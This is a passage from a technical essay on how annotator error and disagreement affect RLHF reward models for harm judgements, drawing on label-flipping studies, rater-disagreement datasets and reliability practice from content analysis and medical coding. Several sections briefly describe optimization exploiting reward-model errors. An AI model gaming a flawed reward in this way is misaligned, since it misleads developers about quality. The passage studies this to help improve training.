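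If the developer knows the error rate, a change to the loss can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this correction for DPO, where it is called robust DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 - e) × loss on the label as given - e × loss on the reversed label]/(1 - 2e).

Averaged over random reversals, the corrected loss equals the loss on error-free labels. The correction removes the bias but not the extra sampling error, so the developer still needs more data than it would with error-free labels. The guide suggests that most real annotation has error rates of 5 to 20%. If random reversals alone caused 63% agreement, the error rate would be 24.5%, which is above that range.

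### What happens when researchers flip labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed a random 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models on the altered data. The table shows how much of their best accuracy the models kept on Anthropic's data, on PKU-SafeRLHF, and on UltraFeedback, a general dataset with AI-generated rankings.

| Reward model | Anthropic | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback |
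|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 92.6% | 95.0% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 84.9% | 93.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 90.7% | 93.6% |

Shen and colleagues call all the datasets extremely robust to noise, but these percentages make the datasets look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy were 65%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave about 51%, which is barely better than guessing.

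The lower figures for Anthropic's data may reflect errors already in its labels. If annotators had reversed 24.5% of the labels at random, reversing another 30% would bring the total to about 40%. Training would then need 24 times as many labels as it would with error-free data, up from 3.8 times.

As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' probabilities moved towards 50%, as the score-gap calculation predicts. On UltraFeedback, this lowered calibration error, the typical difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model had been overconfident, and the noise happened to offset that. The improvement doesn't mean the model had learned more, since a model that always predicted 50% would have no calibration error.

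*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the score gaps on Anthropic's data. For small gaps, the formula predicts that the average gap will halve when 25% of labels are reversed, whatever errors the data already contains. It halved at 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels reversed. With 10% reversed, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

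When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, most of the signal remained, but reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of it. Annotators are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so random flipping may understate the effect of real errors.

Safety preferences may be less vulnerable to label noise than other preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues added random noise to 25% of their training labels, and the average score on RewardBench fell only from 0.843 to 0.804. Scores on its safety questions held up well even under heavier noise, which they attribute to a clearer signal. But many of those questions test whether a model recognises when to refuse, which is easier than deciding which of two refusals is less harmful.

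These experiments add errors to existing labels. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) instead compared real labels with different levels of agreement. The study built four training sets of 2,000 examples each from human comparisons of text summaries. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one reproduced the spread of agreement in the full data, and one was a random sample.

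The set with the full spread of agreement produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate. This fits the cost calculation, since 2,000 labels on pairs that split annotators almost evenly contain little information. The result also suggests that a developer shouldn't keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees. The full-spread model's scores matched experts' ratings of relevance and coherence better than the high-agreement model's scores did, but matched their ratings of factual consistency less well. The test pairs were a random sample, which may have favoured the mixed training sets, and judging summaries may differ from judging harm.

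### Do reward errors grow during optimization?

Even small random errors in a reward model matter more once a developer optimizes an assistant against it, because optimization favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose each response's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer generates four responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response's true value is on average 0.73 above the mean, and the error adds another 0.73 to its score. With 64 responses, both figures are about 1.66. Generating more responses therefore makes the score overstate the improvement by a larger amount, but the chosen response still gets better on average.

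Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a developer can safely push this. In their theory, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting behaviour. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has little to gain and may exploit errors in the reward model.

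In a test of the theory, a large reward model labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. The square-root pattern fit the results well. It still held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

Because of the logarithm in the formula, random errors seem to reduce the gain only slightly. If they had the same effect as dividing 300,000 comparisons by 3.8, the formula would give about 5% less gain. This estimate is rough, and the experiment used a model's labels on general prompts, with noise that depended only on the score gap.

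Wu's results show that a reward model's own scores can be misleading. In a test with 200 prompts, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses, and a reward model trained on the original labels judged the choices. When half the training labels were reversed, the reward model's choices were no better than random, but the scores it gave them kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The judge was also a model, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought of the responses.

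Errors can also grow because optimization changes what the assistant writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that annotators label responses from one version of the assistant, while the optimized version may use styles or loopholes that were rare in the labelled data. The reward model must then extrapolate, so an accuracy of 75% on the original responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on the new ones.

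However, not every reward error does damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of reinforcement learning and finds that an error's effect depends on the response it concerns. Overrating a bad response can misdirect training, but underrating a mediocre one can help, because training may otherwise get stuck on mediocre responses that the assistant already produces often.

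They also prove that a wrong score has almost no effect if the starting assistant hardly ever produces the response. This seems to offer only limited reassurance about rare, severe harms, because the required initial probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

Accuracy on preference pairs does not reflect these differences. Shang and colleagues designed versions of this measure that weight damaging errors more heavily. These usually predicted the trained assistant's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still poorly. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had already found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on RewardBench and people's ratings of the assistants trained with them. A reward model can therefore overcome noisy labels, as measured by test-set accuracy, and still be a poor target for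 optimization.

### When errors depend on the content

Random errors cancel because they are equally likely on every pair, but real errors are probably more common on some pairs than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that the error rate in preference data typically depends on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

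In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of patterned errors by reversing labels according to features of the responses, such as length, instead of at random. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates the probability that each pair's label was flipped and adjusts the loss accordingly. The table shows how often a small language model trained on UltraFeedback preferred the right response in an unaltered test set.

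| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The wrong labels were concentrated on pairs with certain features, so ordinary DPO could learn the errors as if they were preferences. If 40% of labels had been reversed at random, correct labels would still have outnumbered wrong ones three to two on every kind of pair. Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO with 40% of labels reversed, because it assumes the same error rate for every pair.

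When FA-DPO estimates that a label is more likely wrong than right, it can train the model towards the opposite answer. This worked well in the experiment, but the added errors came from the same kind of formula that FA-DPO uses to detect them. Without added errors, assistants trained with FA-DPO beat the starting model about as often as those trained with ordinary DPO. On human labels, the method could overrule annotators who made no mistake but have a different view of harm.

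Correcting for the wrong kind of label error can make a model less accurate than not correcting at all. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels in Anthropic's data to create a bias towards shorter responses. With at least 20% of labels reversed, Dr. DPO, which explicitly models noise, became less accurate than ordinary DPO.

Label errors that vary with content don't always prevent learning. Diochnos describes a case in which the error rate differs between examples but stays below one half on each, so the correct label is always the more likely one. A model that makes no mistakes therefore still has the best expected score, but scoring against these labels may rank imperfect models in the wrong order.

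Suppose annotators make no errors on obvious harms but reverse 45% of labels on subtle ones. A model that is wrong on 5% of all pairs, all of them obvious, loses 5 percentage points of measured accuracy. A second model is wrong on twice as many pairs (10%), all of them subtle, but scores higher. It loses only 1 point because the labels on those pairs are wrong almost as often as they are right.

Deliberate errors are harder still to overcome. Diochnos presents a theorem by Kearns and Li about an adversary who can replace whole examples, not just labels. To guarantee an error rate below 5%, a developer would have to keep the share of corrupted examples below 4.8%. Otherwise, the adversary could target one rare kind of example and supply as many wrong labels for it as there are right ones. When labels are reversed at random, by contrast, a model can learn from them at any reversal rate below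 50%.

Ordinary annotators could do similar damage by accident if they misjudge one kind of harm more often than not. Collecting more labels would then make the model reproduce the mistake more reliably. If annotators chose the wrong answer 60% of the time on 1% of pairs, overall agreement would fall only from 63% to 62.9%, a change that would be easy to miss. The claim that more data can make up for low agreement therefore depends on errors being independent of content, which can't be confirmed from agreement figures.

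## When is disagreement about harm more than error?

Disagreement about harm is more than error when annotators would keep their conflicting answers after a careful second look. They may have read the instructions differently, or they may hold different values. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but doesn't resolve either difference.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses *human label variation* to mean differences between labels that are all plausible. These differences can arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure or several answers are acceptable. Plank counts attention slips as errors, and avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the conflicting views can't all hold.

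### Slips, unstable answers, readings and values

A *random slip* is an accidental answer, such as a click on the wrong button. Slips increase the number of labels a developer needs but do not change the learning limit.

An *unstable answer* is one that the same person might not repeat. If someone's answers vary at random around a weak preference, a model can learn that preference from enough labels. If the person has no view, there is nothing to learn, and predicting an even split is correct. The limit on what a model can learn falls when something irrelevant, such as the wording of a prompt, pushes many people's answers in the same direction.

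Different readings of the instructions can lower the learning limit much further. Suppose a company wants "harmful" to mean likely to cause injury or help with a crime, but some annotators take it to mean offensive, and the two readings conflict on a fifth of pairs. If 60% of annotators use the intended reading, a model with unlimited labels learns the intended answer on every pair, though with small score gaps where the readings conflict. If only 40% do, it learns the wrong answer on every conflicting pair, and the learning limit is 80%. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree on about 90% of pairs in both cases.

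Annotators with *different values* may understand the question in the same way but weigh the considerations differently. One may think that a frank answer about drug doses protects users, while another thinks it encourages drug use. The labels then reflect more than one judgement, so the limit on how well a model can learn from them is undefined until someone decides whose judgement it should learn. A model that matches the majority perfectly is wrong by the minority's standard on every pair where the two groups differ.

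All four sources can produce the same agreement figure, as the table shows for two annotators.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Agreement between the two | Agreement with their own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Each reverses the right answer on 25% of pairs | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Unstable answers | Both have the same settled view on 25% of pairs and answer the rest at random | 62.5% | 62.5% |
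| Different readings | Each applies one reading consistently, and the readings conflict on 37.5% of pairs | 62.5% | 100% |
| Different values | Each applies one set of values consistently, and they conflict on 37.5% of pairs | 62.5% | 100% |

Having people label the same pairs twice separates inconsistency from differences in standards, and collecting many labels per pair separates slips from random answers. To find out whether annotators interpret a disputed term differently or hold different values, a developer can define the term more precisely and ask again. Agreement should rise if they differed only in interpretation. This test is less conclusive than the other two, because agreement may also rise when annotators follow a definition they disagree with.

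### When the pattern matters more than the amount

Reidsma and Carletta argue that researchers should worry more about the form of coders' disagreement than about its amount. In their simulation, described earlier, a coder's overuse of one label inflated the network's measured accuracy once kappa fell below a certain point, while random errors did not.

The kappa below which measured accuracy became misleading depended on how strongly the input was related to the true label. With a very strong relationship, it was about 0.55. With a moderate or strong one, accuracy was already misleading at kappa values that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak one it could be misleading even above 0.8. If a subtle harm leaves only faint clues in the text, a model might therefore learn the annotators' habits instead, even at a kappa of 0.8.

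Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's labels are related to the other's. A relationship suggests a pattern that a model could learn. Finding no relationship is weaker evidence that there is no pattern, since the sample may be too small or the pattern may be of another kind.

This test doesn't work for safe/unsafe labels because, with only two labels, one annotator's answer on a disputed item always reveals the other's. A developer can instead count how often each annotator is the stricter one. If both share a standard and make mistakes at the same rates, the counts should be about equal. The developer can also check whether the disputes cluster around a topic or a style of response.

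### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Professional training doesn't guarantee a shared standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

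Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, so less than a third of the variation in ratings on any factor came from differences between the responses.

The lowest value was for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, meaning how clearly a response stated the AI's limits. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was -0.203. Alpha can be negative even when raters don't rank the responses in opposite orders. If one rater gave every response a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, alpha would be about -0.5, because two ratings of the same response would always differ, while two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would sometimes match.

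The ratings of boundaries had a similar pattern. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues regard this disagreement as a conflict of values that discussion would not resolve, but the psychiatrists also read the rubric differently. If the rubric had specified whether an explicit reminder was necessary, their labels would probably have been much closer, even if they still disagreed about what an AI ought to tell its users.

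The interviews also showed the broader outlook behind each expert's ratings. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and gave the highest average rating (4.19). Expert B (3.76) cared most about whether a response would lead a person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could fail by driving the person away. Expert C (3.64) emphasised cultural context. Across all factors, A's score was higher than C's in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. This imbalance would be very unlikely if the two experts had shared a standard and differed only by random slips.

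The evidence for these outlooks is limited. Each is the view of one person, who described it after finishing the ratings. Nobody rated a response twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from raters being inconsistent with themselves. It is also unclear how C judged harm, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor but later interpret C's high scores on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw more danger.

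Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics. On average, ratings were 0.598 points from their mean for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 points for self-harm. The average distance was marginally higher for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, at 0.602, and lowest for those about ADHD, at 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD was about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.26.

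A much larger group of clinicians seems at first to have agreed far more. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses about serious mental health situations. Their agreement on whether a response was desirable ranged from 71 to 77%, which OpenAI calls fair.

That range is raw agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with an intraclass correlation. If clinicians found half the responses desirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they found 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28, about as low as the psychiatrists' intraclass correlations. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the actual share. Its clinicians also made only one two-way judgement, which hides differences in degree.

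### Does removing inconsistent annotators correct the data?

If many labels are unstable, a developer might improve a dataset by removing the annotators who gave them. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how often annotators contradict themselves. They drew on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't really hold, or formed opinions on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

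Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies out of 100. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline cases.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given very different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. One person scored a chatbot's greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 reflected no real opinion and 14 an opinion formed on the spot. However, all 25 involved either factual questions or routine exchanges such as greetings, so they are weak evidence that people lack opinions about harm. It is also uncertain how common contradictions are in PRISM. They made up 20% of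 683 comparisons in the main results, but 55% of about 44,000 comparisons in a separate check.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared prompts with similar meanings. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%), but some of these prompts did differ in harmfulness. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the differences exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

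To test the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency in another way. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within themes as across them, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

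This ratio doesn't measure whether people would repeat their answers. Suppose a careful annotator gives 10 to mild prompts and 90 to severe ones, whatever the theme. If every theme has the same mix of mild and severe prompts, this annotator's ratio is about 1, the same as for someone who answers at random. Another annotator who ignores severity and gives 80 to every prompt about children and 40 to every prompt about privacy would have a ratio of zero. Removing people with high ratios could therefore remove careful annotators.

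The half of annotators who were more consistent by this measure gave ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, but Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes.

Their headline result, quoted earlier, is that filtering reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the detailed results are lower. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above the midpoint. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and draws from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, which may explain the headline figure. Even a random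 half of the annotators would probably have reversed some verdicts, because so many prompts were borderline.

Removing the less consistent annotators made the average rating stricter, which suggests that filtering selects a different population. If those annotators had applied the same standard with more random error in both directions, removing them would have left the average roughly unchanged. The stricter average could still be a correction if they had given low scores without reading carefully, but consistency alone doesn't show that the stricter judgement is right. Asking the lenient annotators to rate the same prompts again would help distinguish carelessness from leniency, because people with a real but lenient standard should repeat their low ratings.

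Screening by background wouldn't identify these annotators either, because their demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also point out that even a perfect consistency check would miss annotators who consistently apply an unintended reading of "harmful".

### Who finds a response unsafe?

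If values differ between groups of people, the choice of annotators determines what a model learns. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in *DICES Dataset*. They had 123 people in the United States, of various ages and ethnic backgrounds, all rate the same 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. A conversation counted as unsafe if the rater saw a problem on any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar concerns.

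Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The second criterion could also exclude someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe. The other 104 still disagreed often. Which group seemed most united depended on the statistic. Latine raters had the highest agreement with each other on a standard reliability measure, but White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer.

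In a further analysis of the DICES ratings, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but their combinations did. Women reported fewer safety risks than men among Asian raters, but more among White and South Asian raters. Opposite differences like these can cancel out in an overall comparison of men and women, so a developer who checks one trait at a time could miss them. Older raters tended to give fewer unsafe ratings, though the effect of age varied with ethnicity.

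The largest difference in DICES was between the raters and the company's safety experts. The experts' label conflicted with the raters' majority vote on 34% of conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. A model that reproduced the majority vote perfectly would therefore match the experts on 66% of conversations, and most of its errors by the experts' standard would be unsafe conversations labelled safe.

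Majority voting could explain part of that gap. If 40% of raters see a danger, the majority label is still "safe", even though an expert might consider it decisive. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere differences of belief from careless ratings and badly designed questions.

People's backgrounds don't predict their judgements of harm very well. In PluriHarms, features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues point out that traits couldn't explain much in this design, because most of the variation was between prompts. They still found patterns, such as higher harm ratings from people with more experience of online toxicity and lower ones from more educated people. Safety models also predicted the ratings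 significantly better when adapted to individual annotators.

### How reward models treat contested pairs

People also disagree about chatbot responses for reasons that have little to do with harm. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people compared or rated the same responses. When slight differences are excluded, annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely reasons for disagreement into ten categories, which could overlap.

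| Likely reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between complying and refusing | 5% | 4% |
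| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence that preferences matter is stronger than their evidence that mistakes don't. They inferred the reasons for disagreement from the text of each pair of responses without asking the annotators, and mistakes can't be identified from the text alone. If two responses differ in length and one annotator clicks the wrong button, a researcher could attribute the disagreement to length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the reasons, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

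The tests of reward models are more conclusive. One model was trained to predict helpfulness using the annotators' combined ratings in HelpSteer2. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when each response had strong supporters, and 0.86 when most annotators saw a tie. The model therefore favoured one response almost as strongly when annotators were deeply divided as when they agreed on a winner.

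Combining the labels causes part of this problem. A majority vote gives a three-to-one split and a unanimous verdict the same label, so a model trained on these labels can't distinguish them. Training on every annotator's answer made the models less confident in their predictions overall, but didn't teach them to recognise contested pairs.

A single score per response also can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. Even a perfectly fitted model would score two responses equally both when they are equally harmless refusals and when people are evenly split between them and hold strong preferences. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models that predict a range of scores for each response. They tested how often a model could pick out the contested pair of responses when shown it alongside a pair that annotators largely agreed on. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Ordinary reward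 models succeeded 40 to 49% of the time, and the new models 58 to 65%. The two kinds of model were similarly accurate at predicting which response people preferred.

AI judges can be just as decisive. Zhang and colleagues had a judge choose between complying and refusing responses in contested pairs based on prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Such a judge would therefore score a developer lower for following a policy of refusing whenever some users would consider an answer unsafe.

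### Modelling the spread or stating one standard

Researchers can deal with lasting disagreement by training a model to predict the spread of opinion. Plank argues that a single label discards useful information and recommends publishing every annotator's answer. Researchers could then test how closely the model's predicted share for each answer matches the actual share, as well as whether it picks the most popular answer.

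Keeping the spread of ratings also avoids averages that misrepresent the experts. When Expert A gave a response 4 for boundaries and Expert C gave it 2, the average was 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view. Jafari and colleagues would ask experts to state their outlook before rating, and would treat strong disagreement as a reason for an assistant to be more cautious or refer a case to a human.

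A developer who knows the spread of ratings can also choose the cutoff after labeling. With the DICES ratings, for instance, a conversation could count as unsafe if 30% of raters object, without relabeling.

But random slips make such rules less reliable. Suppose ten people label a response that all of them would call safe on reflection, and each has a 5% chance of marking it unsafe by accident. A rule that blocks a response if anyone objects would have a 40% chance of wrongly blocking this one. Requiring two objections lowers the chance to about 9%, but would also ignore a lone annotator who noticed a real danger. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related objection to methods that represent diverse preferences, because some answers may not express a preference. Plank describes separating errors from real variation as an open problem.

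The alternative is to write down one standard and treat departures from it as errors. This suits cases where annotators disagree because they interpret the question differently. If half of them take "harmful" to mean "offensive", a model that learns both meanings reproduces a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question in such cases. A written standard also gives the learning limit a clear meaning, because researchers can check whether a model follows the standard. OpenAI trains ChatGPT and measures its performance using detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations.

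When values conflict, a written standard leaves the conflict in place and moves the decision to the people who write the standard. Jafari and colleagues warn that strict disclaimers may stop users from relying too heavily on an AI but discourage people who have no other support, while looser ones may leave users confused about the AI's role. People who disagree with the standard's choice still face the drawbacks of that choice, even if every annotator applies the standard perfectly.

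The two approaches are less opposed than they seem, because an assistant can usually give only one response. Even a perfect prediction that 30% of people would consider an answer dangerous doesn't settle whether the assistant should give it. The developer still has to choose a cutoff, and can state it or leave it implicit in a majority vote.

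## What raises reliability, and at what cost?

Annotators agree more often when they have detailed rules and practice applying them, and labels become more repeatable when several people judge each pair. Both methods cost money. If preference labels start with a kappa of 0.26, a developer needs about twelve labels per pair to reach the 0.80 that content analysts ask for. AI judges are much cheaper, but both they and some written rules can make labels more consistent without bringing them closer to the intended judgement.

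### Codebooks, pilots and training

Content analysts start with a *codebook*, a document with a definition of each category and rules for borderline cases. A codebook for harmlessness data might define "dangerous instructions" as steps a reader could follow without further research, and include a rule that a recipe inside a short story counts too. In *pilot coding*, two or more coders apply a draft to a small sample and compare their labels, and the researchers rewrite the entries that caused disagreement. Once the coders agree often enough, they work separately, with some overlap so that the researchers can check whether agreement lasts.

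*The effect of self-determination interventions on reading outcomes*, a review of teaching research, followed a typical procedure. A coder learned the manual and had to reach 90% agreement on practice items before starting. Two people then screened the same 269 abstracts, agreed on 93.3% and settled the rest by discussion. About a sixth of the records in the review went on to the next stage. If both screeners accepted that share, chance agreement was 72% and kappa was about 0.76, so a target of 90% raw agreement is less strict than it sounds.

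A pilot can also show that the categories need to change. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses*, Wallnöfer, Burgstaller and colleagues (2024) set out to code the notes in which Swiss doctors list their patients' illnesses. They condensed the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's list of diagnosis codes, into 115 broad codes. A trial on a tenth of the notes showed that some codes overlapped and others never occurred, so they reduced the list to 105. Two physicians then applied these codes to about 27,000 lines of text. Kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 codes and between 0.61 and 0.80 for another 28.

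The codebook required the physicians to choose "no diagnosis" for any line that was ambiguous or named no specific disease, and they did so for 56% of lines. Such a rule raises agreement partly by removing hard decisions. A harm codebook that required annotators to label every doubtful response "safe" would do the same, but borderline harms would be labeled safe too.

Kappa was 0.97 for high blood pressure but only 0.74 for "other diseases of the musculoskeletal system". A coder can usually recognise the first from the doctor's words. Content analysts call this *manifest content* because it is visible on the surface of the text. A reader has to infer *latent content*, such as an article's hostility to its subject. Coders usually agree more easily on manifest content, so researchers may be tempted to replace a latent question with a manifest one. Coders can answer "Does the response name a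 toxic chemical?" more consistently than "Would the response help someone poison a person?", but only the second question is about harm.

### How arbitrary are the thresholds?

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* recommends alpha as the standard coefficient for content analysis because it suits many kinds of data. Krippendorff, whose 0.80 rule was described earlier, advises drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. Nothing in the formula for alpha changes at either threshold. If reliability is the share of variance that comes from real differences between items, an alpha of 0.80 means a fifth of the variance comes from other sources, and an alpha of 0.667 means a third does. Whether that is too much depends on how serious a mistake would be.

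Landis and Koch's 1977 scale for kappa is just as arbitrary, as they acknowledged. It calls values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Defining ICD-10 surrogate variables to estimate the modified frailty index* uses a harsher scale, on which 0.21 to 0.39 is "minimal" and 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak". In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008) print the Landis and Koch grades but call their own kappa of 0.26 "poor", although it falls under "fair". The kappa of 0.26 estimated from Anthropic's data could therefore be called "fair", "minimal" or "poor".

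### Agreement on diagnosis codes

Medical coders have far more detailed rules than most harm annotators, but they often disagree too, especially when they must choose specific codes. *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* (Winkler, Ott and Becher, 2009) compared the codes that two official offices gave to the same 372 deaths. The offices chose the same broad ICD chapter, such as cancers or circulatory diseases, for 78% of deaths, with a kappa of 0.69. They chose the same three-digit code for 56% and the same four-digit code for 46%.

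Some of this disagreement came from the rules. One certificate listed pneumonia as the immediate cause of death, a stroke and heart failure as the conditions that led to it, and heart muscle disease as the underlying illness. One office coded the heart muscle disease, following a rule to choose the condition on the lowest line if it could explain everything above it. The other office followed a different rule and coded the stroke. Winkler and colleagues couldn't tell from the certificate which office was right.

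Agreement on detailed codes is sometimes higher. Lucero Mondaca and Heiss report that a Chilean and an American coder agreed on the four-digit code for the underlying cause of death in 80.6% of cases. Their sample included only cardiovascular deaths of people aged 60 or over.

Common codes aren't always more reliable than rare ones. Misset and colleagues had three physicians code each of 100 intensive care records. Kappa was 0.69 to 0.77 for septicaemia of any kind, but 0.25 to 0.42 for acute respiratory failure, the most frequent code. When *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?* compared hospital codes with a fresh review of the charts, rare conditions had both the lowest kappa (0, for anaemia from blood loss) and the highest (1, for HIV).

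For respiratory failure, agreement was highest (kappa 0.42) between two outside physicians who had both trained in the national coding guidelines. Each had a kappa of only about 0.25 with the treating doctor, who wasn't required to take regular training. Training may explain the gap, but the outside physicians also worked from the same written summary, while the treating doctor had seen the patient.

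### Training, double coding and adjudication

*Field testing a new ICD coding system* (Eastwood, Southern and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. Six coders had 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice on the new ICD-11. Two coders were then tested on coding the patient's main condition, using only broad codes, and had a kappa of 0.50 after 40 charts. After more training, discussion and expert advice, kappa reached 0.88 by the 60th chart.

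The improvement is probably real but less certain than it looks. Even perfect agreement on the last 20 charts would have raised kappa for all 60 only to about 0.67. The 0.88 must therefore describe later charts alone or count settled disagreements as agreements. If it describes the last 20 charts, two more disagreements would have pushed it below 0.80. The coders also stopped training once kappa passed 0.80. High agreement on one batch by chance can end training too early, so later agreement may be lower.

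In double coding with adjudication, two people label every item and a third decides when they disagree. The largest example is India's Million Death Study, in which physicians infer causes of death from interviews with the families. Aleksandrowicz, Malhotra and colleagues (2014) report in *Performance criteria for verbal autopsy-based systems to estimate national causes of death* that two physicians initially agreed on almost two thirds of deaths between the ages of 5 and 69. When they disagreed, they saw each other's codes and reasons, which settled about half of those cases, usually because one physician accepted the other's code. A senior physician decided the rest.

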